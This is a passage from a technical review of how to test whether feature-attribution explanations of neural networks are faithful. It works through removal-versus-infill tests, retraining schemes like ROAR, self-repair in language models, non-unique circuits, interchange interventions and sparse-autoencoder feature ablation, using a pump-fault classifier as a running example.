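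With images, the bias can go the other way. Important pixels often form a patch, while random pixels are scattered. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared the two shapes using bird photographs and networks retrained on the damaged images. Removing a random half of the pixels left an accuracy of 70.99%, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left only 28.15%. Scattered gaps destroy less information because the neighboring pixels remain. But Hooker and colleagues' result of 0.5% shows that scattered gaps can sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that was not trained on images with such gaps. Removing random pixels may therefore lower accuracy more than removing a good explanation's patch, even though it destroys less information. Random patches of the same size and shape would make a fairer control.

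Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found cases in which ordinary removal tests preferred worse explanations. They took an explanation they assumed was good and added increasing amounts of random noise to it, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. They checked whether each test recovered this order when it removed the most important features first. On their scale, −1 is perfect and +1 is exactly backward. For one explanation method on small photographs, the ordinary test scored +0.81. On movie-review sentences it scored −1.00, so how well the test ranks explanations depends heavily on the data and the network.

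### ICE: when two removal methods disagree

With ICE, Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations still beat random ones when the removal method changes. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: judging short movie-review sentences, judging long movie reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. They scored words either by the model's attention or by its *gradient*, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. This made 56 configurations, with 500 examples per dataset.

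The main experiment is a sufficiency test. It keeps the top-ranked 20% of *tokens* (words or word fragments), removes the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty)),

where s is the model's score for its prediction. Suppose a model gives a sentence a 0.78 probability of being positive. That falls to 0.72 with only the highlighted tokens and 0.50 with no text at all. Retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. If the highlighted tokens beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%.

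Basu and Chakraborty removed the other tokens in two ways. *Deletion* leaves only a fragment, such as "gorgeous seductive." *Retrieval infill* fills the gaps with text from other examples, after filtering out words that would reveal the answer.

| Model and task | Word scores | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence logic | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
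| Llama 3.2, sentence logic | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence logic | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, news topics | Attention | 51.7% | 42.7% |

On the sentence-logic task, the tokens that Llama 3.2's attention ranked highest beat about 43 of the 50 random sets with deletion, but only about 21 with infill. An engineer who used only deletion would therefore call the explanation faithful, but would have called it slightly worse than random using only infill. The removal method also changes which explanation method looks better, since attention is 3 points ahead of the gradient with deletion but 41 points behind with infill.

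The removal methods gave different results even though both tests included a random control. The 42.6% and 86.4% figures may both be valid, because the tests measure different things. Deletion tests whether the highlighted words are enough by themselves, while infill tests whether they still decide the answer when surrounded by unrelated text that may favor a different one. An explanation could therefore pass one test and fail the other even if neither input confused the model.

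The 44-point gap is also an extreme case. For attention on the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave a higher win rate than infill in 14 of 21 configurations, but the median difference was only 1.7 points. The average was 4.6 points, and it would be 2.7 without the Llama 3.2 case. Switching methods moved the win rate across 50% in only three of all 28 attention configurations, and one of those changes was from 50.3% to 49.4%. On long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves badly broken text.

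A third removal method made an even larger difference in a small side experiment. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens with an unknown-word marker in 100 examples for GPT-2, the win rate for attention was 12.9%, compared with 59.8% when they deleted tokens. They concluded that this kind of masking makes models of this type produce degenerate output, and left it out of their main tests.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 configurations had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used the gradient. In one example, the gradient ranked the word "a" highest in a sentence containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive," and its selection lost to every random set. But 16 of the 18 had win rates between 40% and 50%, and a result such as 49.6% is probably indistinguishable from chance, because the paper reports margins of error of about 2 to 6 points for other configurations.

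Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations did better when they matched the words people had marked as important. Across three models and both scoring methods, the correlation between this match and win rate was practically zero (−0.02 to 0.03). The result comes from a single dataset, but it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by how sensible an explanation looks.

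Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both removal methods and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. In four examples where the gradient ranked function words above the obvious sentiment words, both methods gave a win rate of 0%. In configurations that Basu and Chakraborty considered faithful, both gave more than 77%. But apart from the high win rates, the paper offers little evidence that those explanations were faithful, so it is unclear how far agreement can be trusted in less obvious cases.

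### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues had earlier tried to solve the problem by retraining the network instead of changing the filler. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), uses the explanation to score the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring ones with the average color, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The better the explanation, the less accurate the new network should be.

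The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative. It removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

With retraining, three popular ways of scoring pixels did worse than random scores on three photograph datasets, although they had seemed to work without it. These were plain gradients, guided backpropagation and *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Only certain methods that combined many noisy estimates clearly beat random scores. Many researchers found these results hard to reconcile with the mathematical arguments for methods such as integrated gradients.

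Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of the conflict to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so those with strongly negative scores stay in the image, and these often lie on the object.

Suppose a network tells kites from eagles and starts with a raw score of 1 for each bird, which gives each a probability of 0.50. A hooked beak raises the kite's raw score by 0.5 and the eagle's by 2. The probability of "kite" falls to 0.18, so the explanation gives the beak a negative score in pictures of kites and a positive score in pictures of eagles. ROAR then removes the beak from the eagle pictures but leaves it in the kite pictures. The retrained network can identify kites from the presence of a beak, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks bad. Cai and colleagues call this the *Sign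 issue*.

Hooker and colleagues' own results fit this account. When they squared the scores, which makes every score positive, the three popular methods went from worse than random to slightly better. But squaring alone did not produce the much larger gains of the best combined methods, so the sign of the scores may not explain the whole result.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. When they did this on three image datasets, integrated gradients did consistently better than the two other methods they tested, while under ROAR all three again did worse than random. They count this as a success partly because theory favors integrated gradients, which risks assuming what the test is supposed to show. But the test doesn't always favor integrated gradients. In a larger experiment, the method did well on one network but barely better than random on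 another. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that it barely separated good methods from bad ones.

Another weakness of ROAR is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on that side, and a retrained network can read the answer from the hole. In an experiment with ten types of object, a network that saw only the shapes of the holes was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images.

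One remedy is to fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, which makes it hard to detect which pixels were removed. With this change, removing the most important pixels first ranked explanations in much the same order with or without retraining the network. The rank correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.15 to 0.84, so the test could skip retraining and save about 99% of the computing time.

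Song and colleagues blurred finished explanations. Blurring cannot add any information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with Rong and colleagues' method. A better score on either test is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is more faithful.

### Does a retrained network still test the original one?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR does not test the network that produced the explanation. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR shows more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

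In the pump example, suppose vibration and motor current carry the same evidence, but the original classifier uses only vibration. If the engineer removes vibration and retrains, the new classifier can learn to use motor current and be just as accurate. Vibration would then look unimportant under ROAR, even though the original diagnosis depended on it. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more features until accuracy suddenly falls. This can reveal a set of redundant features, but not which of them the original classifier used.

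Hase and colleagues argue instead that, for a single trained network, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the drop. In their view, asking what the network would have done if inputs with replaced features were familiar is a question about a different network with different training.

They still object to off-distribution tests because the results depend on things that people don't expect an explanation to reflect. For example, a network might learn to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and compares the two predictions. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the prediction for it depends largely on the network's starting weights and training settings. The word's importance score then depends on those weights and settings as well as on what the network learned about the word.

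*Counterfactual Training* addresses this by training the network on incomplete texts. Every batch of training examples also includes copies with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random, so the researcher can test the same network that makes the decisions. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness scores fell, in one case by 24 points, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores of ordinary networks. The method cannot help explain a network that is already in service.

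To test an existing network, Zheng and colleagues continue training a copy of it on inputs with random parts removed. These parts don't depend on any explanation, so the copy cannot learn to infer the answer from the shape of what an explanation removes. They then remove only a random portion of the features the explanation highlights, and never more than the copy has learned to handle.

On sensor data for detecting boiler faults, which resembles the pump example, they compared how well several tests ranked explanations in the correct order when the least important features were removed first. Their method scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect, against 0.36 for ROAR and 0.22 for ordinary removal. But the retrained copy can still differ from the original network. Cai and colleagues try to keep it closer to the original in one version of their test by retraining only the final layer. Basu and Chakraborty's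 test, ICE, involves no retraining, so it also works when researchers cannot change the model.

Internal faithfulness concerns the original network's decision, so the engineer needs results from the unmodified classifier, preferably with more than one realistic filler. A retrained copy can provide a second check, but its results need careful interpretation. If removing vibration causes a large drop in the original and none in the copy, the original may have been reacting to a strange input, or the copy may have learned to use motor current instead. The engineer can check for the second possibility by also removing motor current and seeing whether the copy then fails.

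## Can a decision depend on a group that is not the mechanism behind it?

Suppose the pump explanation passes every check so far. The engineer may now want to conclude that vibration and oil temperature are the mechanism by which the classifier reached its diagnosis. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Removing the groups lowers the score more than removing random groups does.
2. The size of the drop shows how much the groups contribute when the network is intact.
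3. Groups that contribute a lot carry the information that decides the answer.
4. No other groups would pass the same test.

The test supports only the claim about the drop. The other premises can all be false, even for a classifier that follows a one-line rule.

### Three one-line classifiers

Three small hypothetical classifiers output 1 for "worn" and 0 for "healthy." Each uses two signals, each on (1) or off (0), and ignores ten others, so removing random signals usually doesn't change the output.

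- **OR** outputs 1 if at least one of its signals is on.
- **XOR** outputs 1 if exactly one of its signals is on.
- **Gated** outputs 1 if both of its signals are on. Its first signal is a power signal that is on for every pump, so only the second distinguishes worn pumps from healthy ones.

Each signal except the power signal is on in half of all pumps, independently of the others. The engineer replaces a signal either with zero or with its value from another pump, averaged over many pumps. The table gives the resulting drop for a pump that the classifier classifies as worn.

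| Classifier and input | Replacement | Drop without first signal | Drop without second signal | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on | Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR, both on | Other pumps | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| XOR, only first on | Zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, only first on | Other pumps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gated, both on | Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gated, both on | Other pumps | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

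In the OR classifier, the two signals are redundant, so removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Removing a signal that the classifier uses therefore has the same result as removing one it ignores.

In the XOR classifier, the two signals matter only together, so someone who knew only one could do no better than guess the output. When values from other pumps replace the removed signals, removing either signal causes a drop of 0.5, and so does removing both. The separate drops add up to twice the joint drop, so they cannot be shares of the credit for the decision. Replacing the removed signals with zeros gives a different but equally misleading result. The first signal gets all the credit, only because the second was already off.

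The gated classifier shows that ablating a group can do more damage than ablating random groups even when the group carries no information about which diagnosis is right. Setting the power signal to zero does as much damage as removing the signal that identifies worn bearings. But the power signal is the same for every pump, so copying it from another pump changes nothing, and it cannot explain why one pump got a different diagnosis from its neighbor.

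Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information specific to any particular answer.

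### When the network compensates for the damage

Both signals in the OR classifier are active from the start. A network can also contain parts that do more only after another part fails. Researchers call this *self-repair* and measure it by comparing a component's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component adds straight to the score for the answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the component and let the rest of the network respond.

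*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport an athlete played. When one attention layer's output was replaced with its output for other prompts, a later attention layer often raised the original answer's score more than it had before. Some late layers that normally lower that score also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

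Compensation on this scale could reverse a ranking. If a layer adds 1.0 to the score and later layers make up 0.7 after its removal, the score drops by only 0.3. Removing a layer that adds 0.5 and has no backup would lower the score by 0.5. McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme case with the formula y = x + f, where f is 0 while x has its normal value u, but becomes u if anything changes x. The output is u when the network is intact, entirely because of x, and is still u when x is set to zero.

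Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found that repair was usually partial and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. An engineer therefore cannot correct the measured drop for self-repair by multiplying it by a fixed number.

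Some of this repair is a side effect of how language models rescale their activations before producing an output. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The figure may partly reflect the strange inputs that ablation creates.

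They also describe a case in which the small drop is arguably correct. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to the score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the score drops by 0.3, the two components' combined contribution in the intact network. The drop alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which a backup component adds 0.7 only after the removal. The drop would again be 0.3, but the first component would have contributed the full 1.0 in the intact network.

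Such cancellation seems to be common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families systematically undo part of what the previous layer just added. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could switch from opposing that contribution to reinforcing it, mostly early in the network. They caution that this switch may be unrelated to the normal cancellation, because the edit puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

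Ablation can help find important components despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides them. However, a search may wrongly include or leave out components near the cutoff.

### How many groups can pass?

A set that beats 95% of random sets is only in the top 5%. In a small language model with 10,296 pairs of attention heads, 514 pairs and more than 24,000 sets of three could meet that standard, and they can hardly all be the one mechanism behind the decision.

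In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that they could make a language model refuse more harmful requests by zeroing sets of weight rows with very little overlap. To find rows that lead the model to comply, they used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for an output backward through the network. With either method, Llama 3.1 8B refused 82% to 95% of requests involving hate or crime, up from less than half. Of all the rows that either method placed in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were on both lists. Two random lists would share about 0.5%.

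Random rows from the same layers were much less effective. For hate requests, LRP's rows led to refusal 81% of the time, against an average of 27% for random rows. Eswar and colleagues drew only three random sets for each of five types of request, so the smallest possible p-value for any one type is 1/4. But for every type, LRP's rows led to a higher refusal rate than all three random sets, by more than 40 percentage points.

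Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as redundant and don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique. This redundancy differs from that of the OR classifier, where removing one of two signals changes nothing. When two separate removals each change the behavior, they may be disrupting different steps of the same process. In Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients favored early layers and LRP favored late ones, which fits that interpretation, although the paper doesn't test it.

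Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly on their own. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 interpretations in total. In a wider set of experiments, the median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five.

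Many of these explanations may differ only trivially, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. But preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to pick out a sparse set of connections in GPT-2 that could do the indirect object task alone. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those connections. Both sets were 100% accurate, though they shared only 96 of 2,351 connections. They conclude that a model can contain several mechanisms for one task, all of them part of its normal operation.

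The experiment doesn't show that the intact model has two independent routes to the answer. Removing the first set and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Yet the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections. The second set must therefore depend on some of the 96 connections it shares with the first, or work only when most of the model is removed.

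Different circuits may also reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that its structurally distinct circuits are functionally interchangeable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' argument but finds that its own alternative circuits are not interchangeable. The number of circuits that pass a test therefore does not reliably indicate the number of mechanisms.

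Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behavior or helps people control it. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether a broken vibration sensor would spoil the diagnosis. But one who wants to know how the classifier weighs vibration against temperature needs evidence that rules out other explanations.

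### The case for ablation

In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that ablating attention heads is the strongest available method for validating mechanistic explanations. They contrast ablation with diagrams of which words a head attends to. Earlier studies had changed these attention patterns dramatically without changing the model's predictions, and had removed heavily attended words with little effect. Kadem and Zheng argue that if removing a head makes the model worse, the head must have been contributing causally.

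This is a good argument that the model depends on the head, which observation alone cannot establish. The argument is stronger when the damage is selective. In one experiment the review describes, removing heads associated with countries hurt answers to geography questions but not other questions. In another, suppressing 32 heads reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. Removing a power signal that every decision needs would have damaged all of them. Selective damage therefore makes it less likely that the heads carry such a signal, although they could still carry one that plays a supporting role for one type of question.

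Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, that one head may do several jobs, and that backup heads complicate the results. They also compare ablation only with methods that don't intervene, so the comparison doesn't show that removing a head is better than changing it in other ways.

### Swapping values to test a stated mechanism

An *interchange intervention* gives a group the value it would have had on a different input. It tests a specific hypothesis about what the group represents:

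1. State what the group represents and how the rest of the network uses it.
2. Run the network on a second input and record the group's value.
3. Run the network on the first input again, with the recorded value copied in.
4. Check whether the output is the one that the hypothesis predicts.

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of correct predictions over many pairs of inputs. In the gated classifier, suppose the engineer copies signals from a healthy pump's run into a worn pump's run. Copying the power signal leaves the answer unchanged, so that signal does not carry the diagnosis, whereas copying the other signal changes the answer to "healthy."

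Replacing a component is a stricter test than erasing it because we can check for a particular new output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, gives a prediction for each test. If the model uses a component, erasing it should move the explanation away from the original one, and replacing it should move the explanation toward a specific alternative. General damage to the model could produce the first result but is much less likely to produce the second.

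*Circuit Condensation* (2026) applied interchange interventions to the indirect object circuit in GPT-2. Swapping the outputs of the heads that write the final name produced the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, but this is a fairly easy test because many accounts of the circuit would lead to the same prediction. Swapping the intermediate heads that feed into those heads produced the predicted answer 64.5% of the time, against 1% for random connections. That is far above the random control, but it also means that more than a third of the proposed algorithm's predictions failed in this test.

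Yavuz also tested two-step questions by replacing some neurons' values with values from another question. One was a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, with Simba as the intermediate step. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the film's main character, the model answered "Simba." Across three small models, such swaps made the model favor the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping 12 random neurons never did. But copying values from an unrelated two-step question also removed about 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect was disruption. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

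The full group of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and for the *Lion King* riddle four neurons were enough in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

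Even perfect interchange accuracy may not identify the mechanism behind a decision. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR on their small network. Both matched it perfectly, and between them they fitted it in 159 ways. A swap can also work through the wrong pathway. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a study in which changing part of a model's activations altered its behavior through a normally dormant pathway instead of the one that carried the feature.

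*Causal scrubbing* tests a hypothesis by making changes that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is correct. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, explains that the researcher first specifies which components and pathways produce the behavior, then changes the parts that the hypothesis leaves out. The researcher can also swap values between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, such as the vibration readings of two pumps that both shake badly.

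Scrubbing can reveal a backup that removal misses. Suppose the engineer believes that the OR classifier uses only its first signal. Then replacing the second signal with its value from a random pump should never change the output. But when the first signal is off, which is half the time, the replacement changes the output half the time. The hypothesis therefore fails on a quarter of all pumps, which shows that the classifier also uses the second signal.

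Researchers can also use scrubbing to choose between rival hypotheses. *The Key Handoff* (2026) tested whether an internal state that a language model uses to look something up carries the key, the answer or the row. In all three models, swaps that kept the key the same preserved the state's effect better than swaps that kept the answer or the row the same.

### Finding a circuit before there is a hypothesis

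Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both need a hypothesis to test, and researchers often have to find a circuit before they can form that hypothesis. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models). For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task, fixing every deleted part at its average value over the training data.

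Average-value ablation is practical for such a search because it needs only one stored number for each part, so an algorithm can try a huge number of deletions before anyone knows what the parts represent. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing it severely reduced performance. These results concerned only whether the circuits were necessary and sufficient, so for three of them the researchers also worked out what the parts did and checked their descriptions by swapping activations.

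One of these circuits seemed to track how deeply a list was nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. If so, a longer list should dilute the average and make the model close the list incorrectly. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a specific error on new inputs is much better evidence of a mechanism than a large drop in performance after ablation.

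### How far do these results generalize?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that an ablation result supports a claim about the effect of that kind of ablation on the prompts tested. If changing some activations makes a language model refuse harmful requests, researchers can say that the change affects refusal under those conditions. They cannot yet say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

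Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for explanations that an experiment cannot distinguish. For example, looking at two iron filings and weighing them won't reveal which one is magnetized, but bringing a magnet near them will. For the gated classifier, replacing signals with zero leaves the power signal and the diagnostic signal in the same class, but swapping values between pumps separates them.

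Testing more inputs can show that a dependence is widespread without showing what role the group plays. Yavuz's nearly constant neurons showed no sign of carrying the answer, but ablating them reduced the correct answer's lead by 24% on ten new capital questions, almost as much as on the original ten. The neurons that changed "Scar" to "Simba" still worked when Yavuz rephrased the riddle, but they generalized less well, with much weaker effects on other two-step questions.

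## Do features ranked important in language models beat random ones when removed?

Usually they do. In 2026, several groups of researchers ranked the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), removed some from a model, and measured the damage. Where they included random features as a control, removing the features ranked important nearly always did more damage, but the margin ranged from almost nothing to most of the model's accuracy. Some rankings predicted how much changing a feature alters the output, but not which answer the change favors.

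### Features chosen by their activity

Some of the clearest positive results came from features chosen without attribution scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma-2-2B four tasks that depend on the prompt. The model had to continue a random sequence of words that had appeared earlier, choose a label defined in the prompt, complete a made-up rule such as "every storpist is a stopin," or translate a word. For each task, they selected the SAE features active on at least 90% of the examples. Repeating this with three types of SAE gave 12 sets of 4 to 78 features.

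They removed each set at the last position of the prompt, using only examples that the intact model answered correctly. As a control, they removed 20 random sets with the same number of features and similar activity. In the labeling task, removing nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The difference was smallest in the sequence task, where accuracy was 95.7% without the chosen features and 98.3% without the random ones. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy more in all 12 cases, by at least four standard deviations of the random results.

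A feature that is active on almost every example could still resemble the power signal in the gated classifier, which every decision needs but which doesn't determine the answer. Some of the selected features recurred across tasks; with one type of SAE, the sequence and labeling sets shared 4 of their 10 distinct features. Hoang and colleagues also found that removing the same feature usually favored different words in different prompts, so these features were important to the tasks without consistently favoring the same words.

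Features that respond to one particular word are a simpler case, because removing one should lower the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 layer tests in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removing such a feature lowered the score significantly more than removing random features of similar strength. The result depended partly on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the difference was significant in 18 of 25 layers with one family of SAEs but only 9 of 26 with another.

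*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared features that had a clear meaning with control features active on the same prompt. Removing the meaningful features changed the next-word probabilities far more. The median KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.02 to 0.38 for the meaningful features and 0.0001 to 0.005 for the controls. However, each test used the prompt that activated the meaningful feature most strongly, which probably favored that feature.

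### When attribution methods agree with one another

Attribution scores are supposed to predict which features matter without the need to remove each one. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this with GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features, and sentences from movie reviews. They trained two *probes*, small classifiers that use the SAE features at the last token of a sentence to predict whether the review is positive. The linear probe, which adds up the features with fixed weights, was 76.1% accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was 73.5% accurate. The main comparison covered the 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

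They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times input. SHAP computes or approximates Shapley values, and gradient times input multiplies the probe's sensitivity to a feature by the feature's distance from its average.

The three methods must give identical scores on the linear probe. The probe's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where xⱼ is the activation of feature j and wⱼ is its weight. Let μⱼ be feature j's average activation in a background sample.

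- **Gradient times input:** the gradient for feature j is wⱼ, so the score is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ).
- **Integrated gradients:** the method averages the gradient along a path from the background average to the actual sentence. The gradient is wⱼ everywhere on the path, so the score is the same.
- **SHAP:** the method averages the effect of changing feature j from its background value to its actual value in many combinations with other features. In a linear probe, the other features make no difference to this effect, so the average is again wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ).

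Perfect agreement here follows from algebra, so it is not evidence for or against faithfulness. It also inflates one of the paper's counts. Four of the eight tests on the linear probe remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but three of those four are the same test under different names. Only four of the eight tests are distinct, and two of those distinct tests remained significant.

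The methods can disagree on the neural network because its gradient changes with the input. The rank correlations between their scores were 0.42, 0.62 and 0.80, which is moderate to strong agreement.

### Testing the scores in GPT-2 itself

To measure the features' effects on GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed them inside the model, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how much the difference between its next-word scores for "wonderful" and "awful" changed. They used GPT-2's output instead of the probe's because they wanted to know whether the features mattered to the language model, not just to a classifier attached to it. A test on the linear probe would also have been too easy to pass, because setting a feature to its background average lowers the probe's output by exactly wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is the feature's attribution score.

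An explanation can be faithful to the probe and still fail this test if the probe and GPT-2 rely on different features, so a poor result doesn't show that the methods misdescribe the probe.

The main comparison used *steering*, which adds to a feature's activation instead of removing it. The table gives the rank correlation between the features' scores and their measured effects.

| Source of the scores | Importance | Direction |
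|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

*Significant after correction for multiple testing.

The methods agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. This agreement is weak evidence because the methods explain the same probe and use much of the same information, so they can make the same errors. Some results were significant, but when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the individual results remained significant after correction.

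The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction much better than the scores computed from those weights, probably because of how the scores were averaged. A feature's average score is its weight, wⱼ, times the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The size of the score can still be informative, because features with large weights and variable activations tend to get larger scores.

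### The control for inactive features

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared these averaged scores with local scores, which describe a single sentence. For each of 100 sentences, they ablated the top 20 features from each ranking and correlated the features' scores with the effects.

On the linear probe, the local scores had an average correlation of 0.41 with importance, compared with −0.27 for the average scores. The local scores could have correlated better only because they reflected which features were active. Many features with high average scores were inactive in any given sentence, so removing them changed nothing.

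The advantage disappeared when only active features were included. For the linear probe, the correlations were 0.20 for local scores and 0.29 for averaged ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For the neural network, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.37, so the averaged scores were clearly better.

The local scores kept their advantage in predicting direction. Among active features, their correlations were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. Most of this gap comes from the averaged scores' negative correlations, since the local scores predicted direction only weakly. If chance set the signs of the averaged scores, one unlucky background sample could have caused the same errors in all 100 sentences. The very small p-values for the gap would not rule this out, because they treat the sentences as independent evidence.

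### Sentences with a known change

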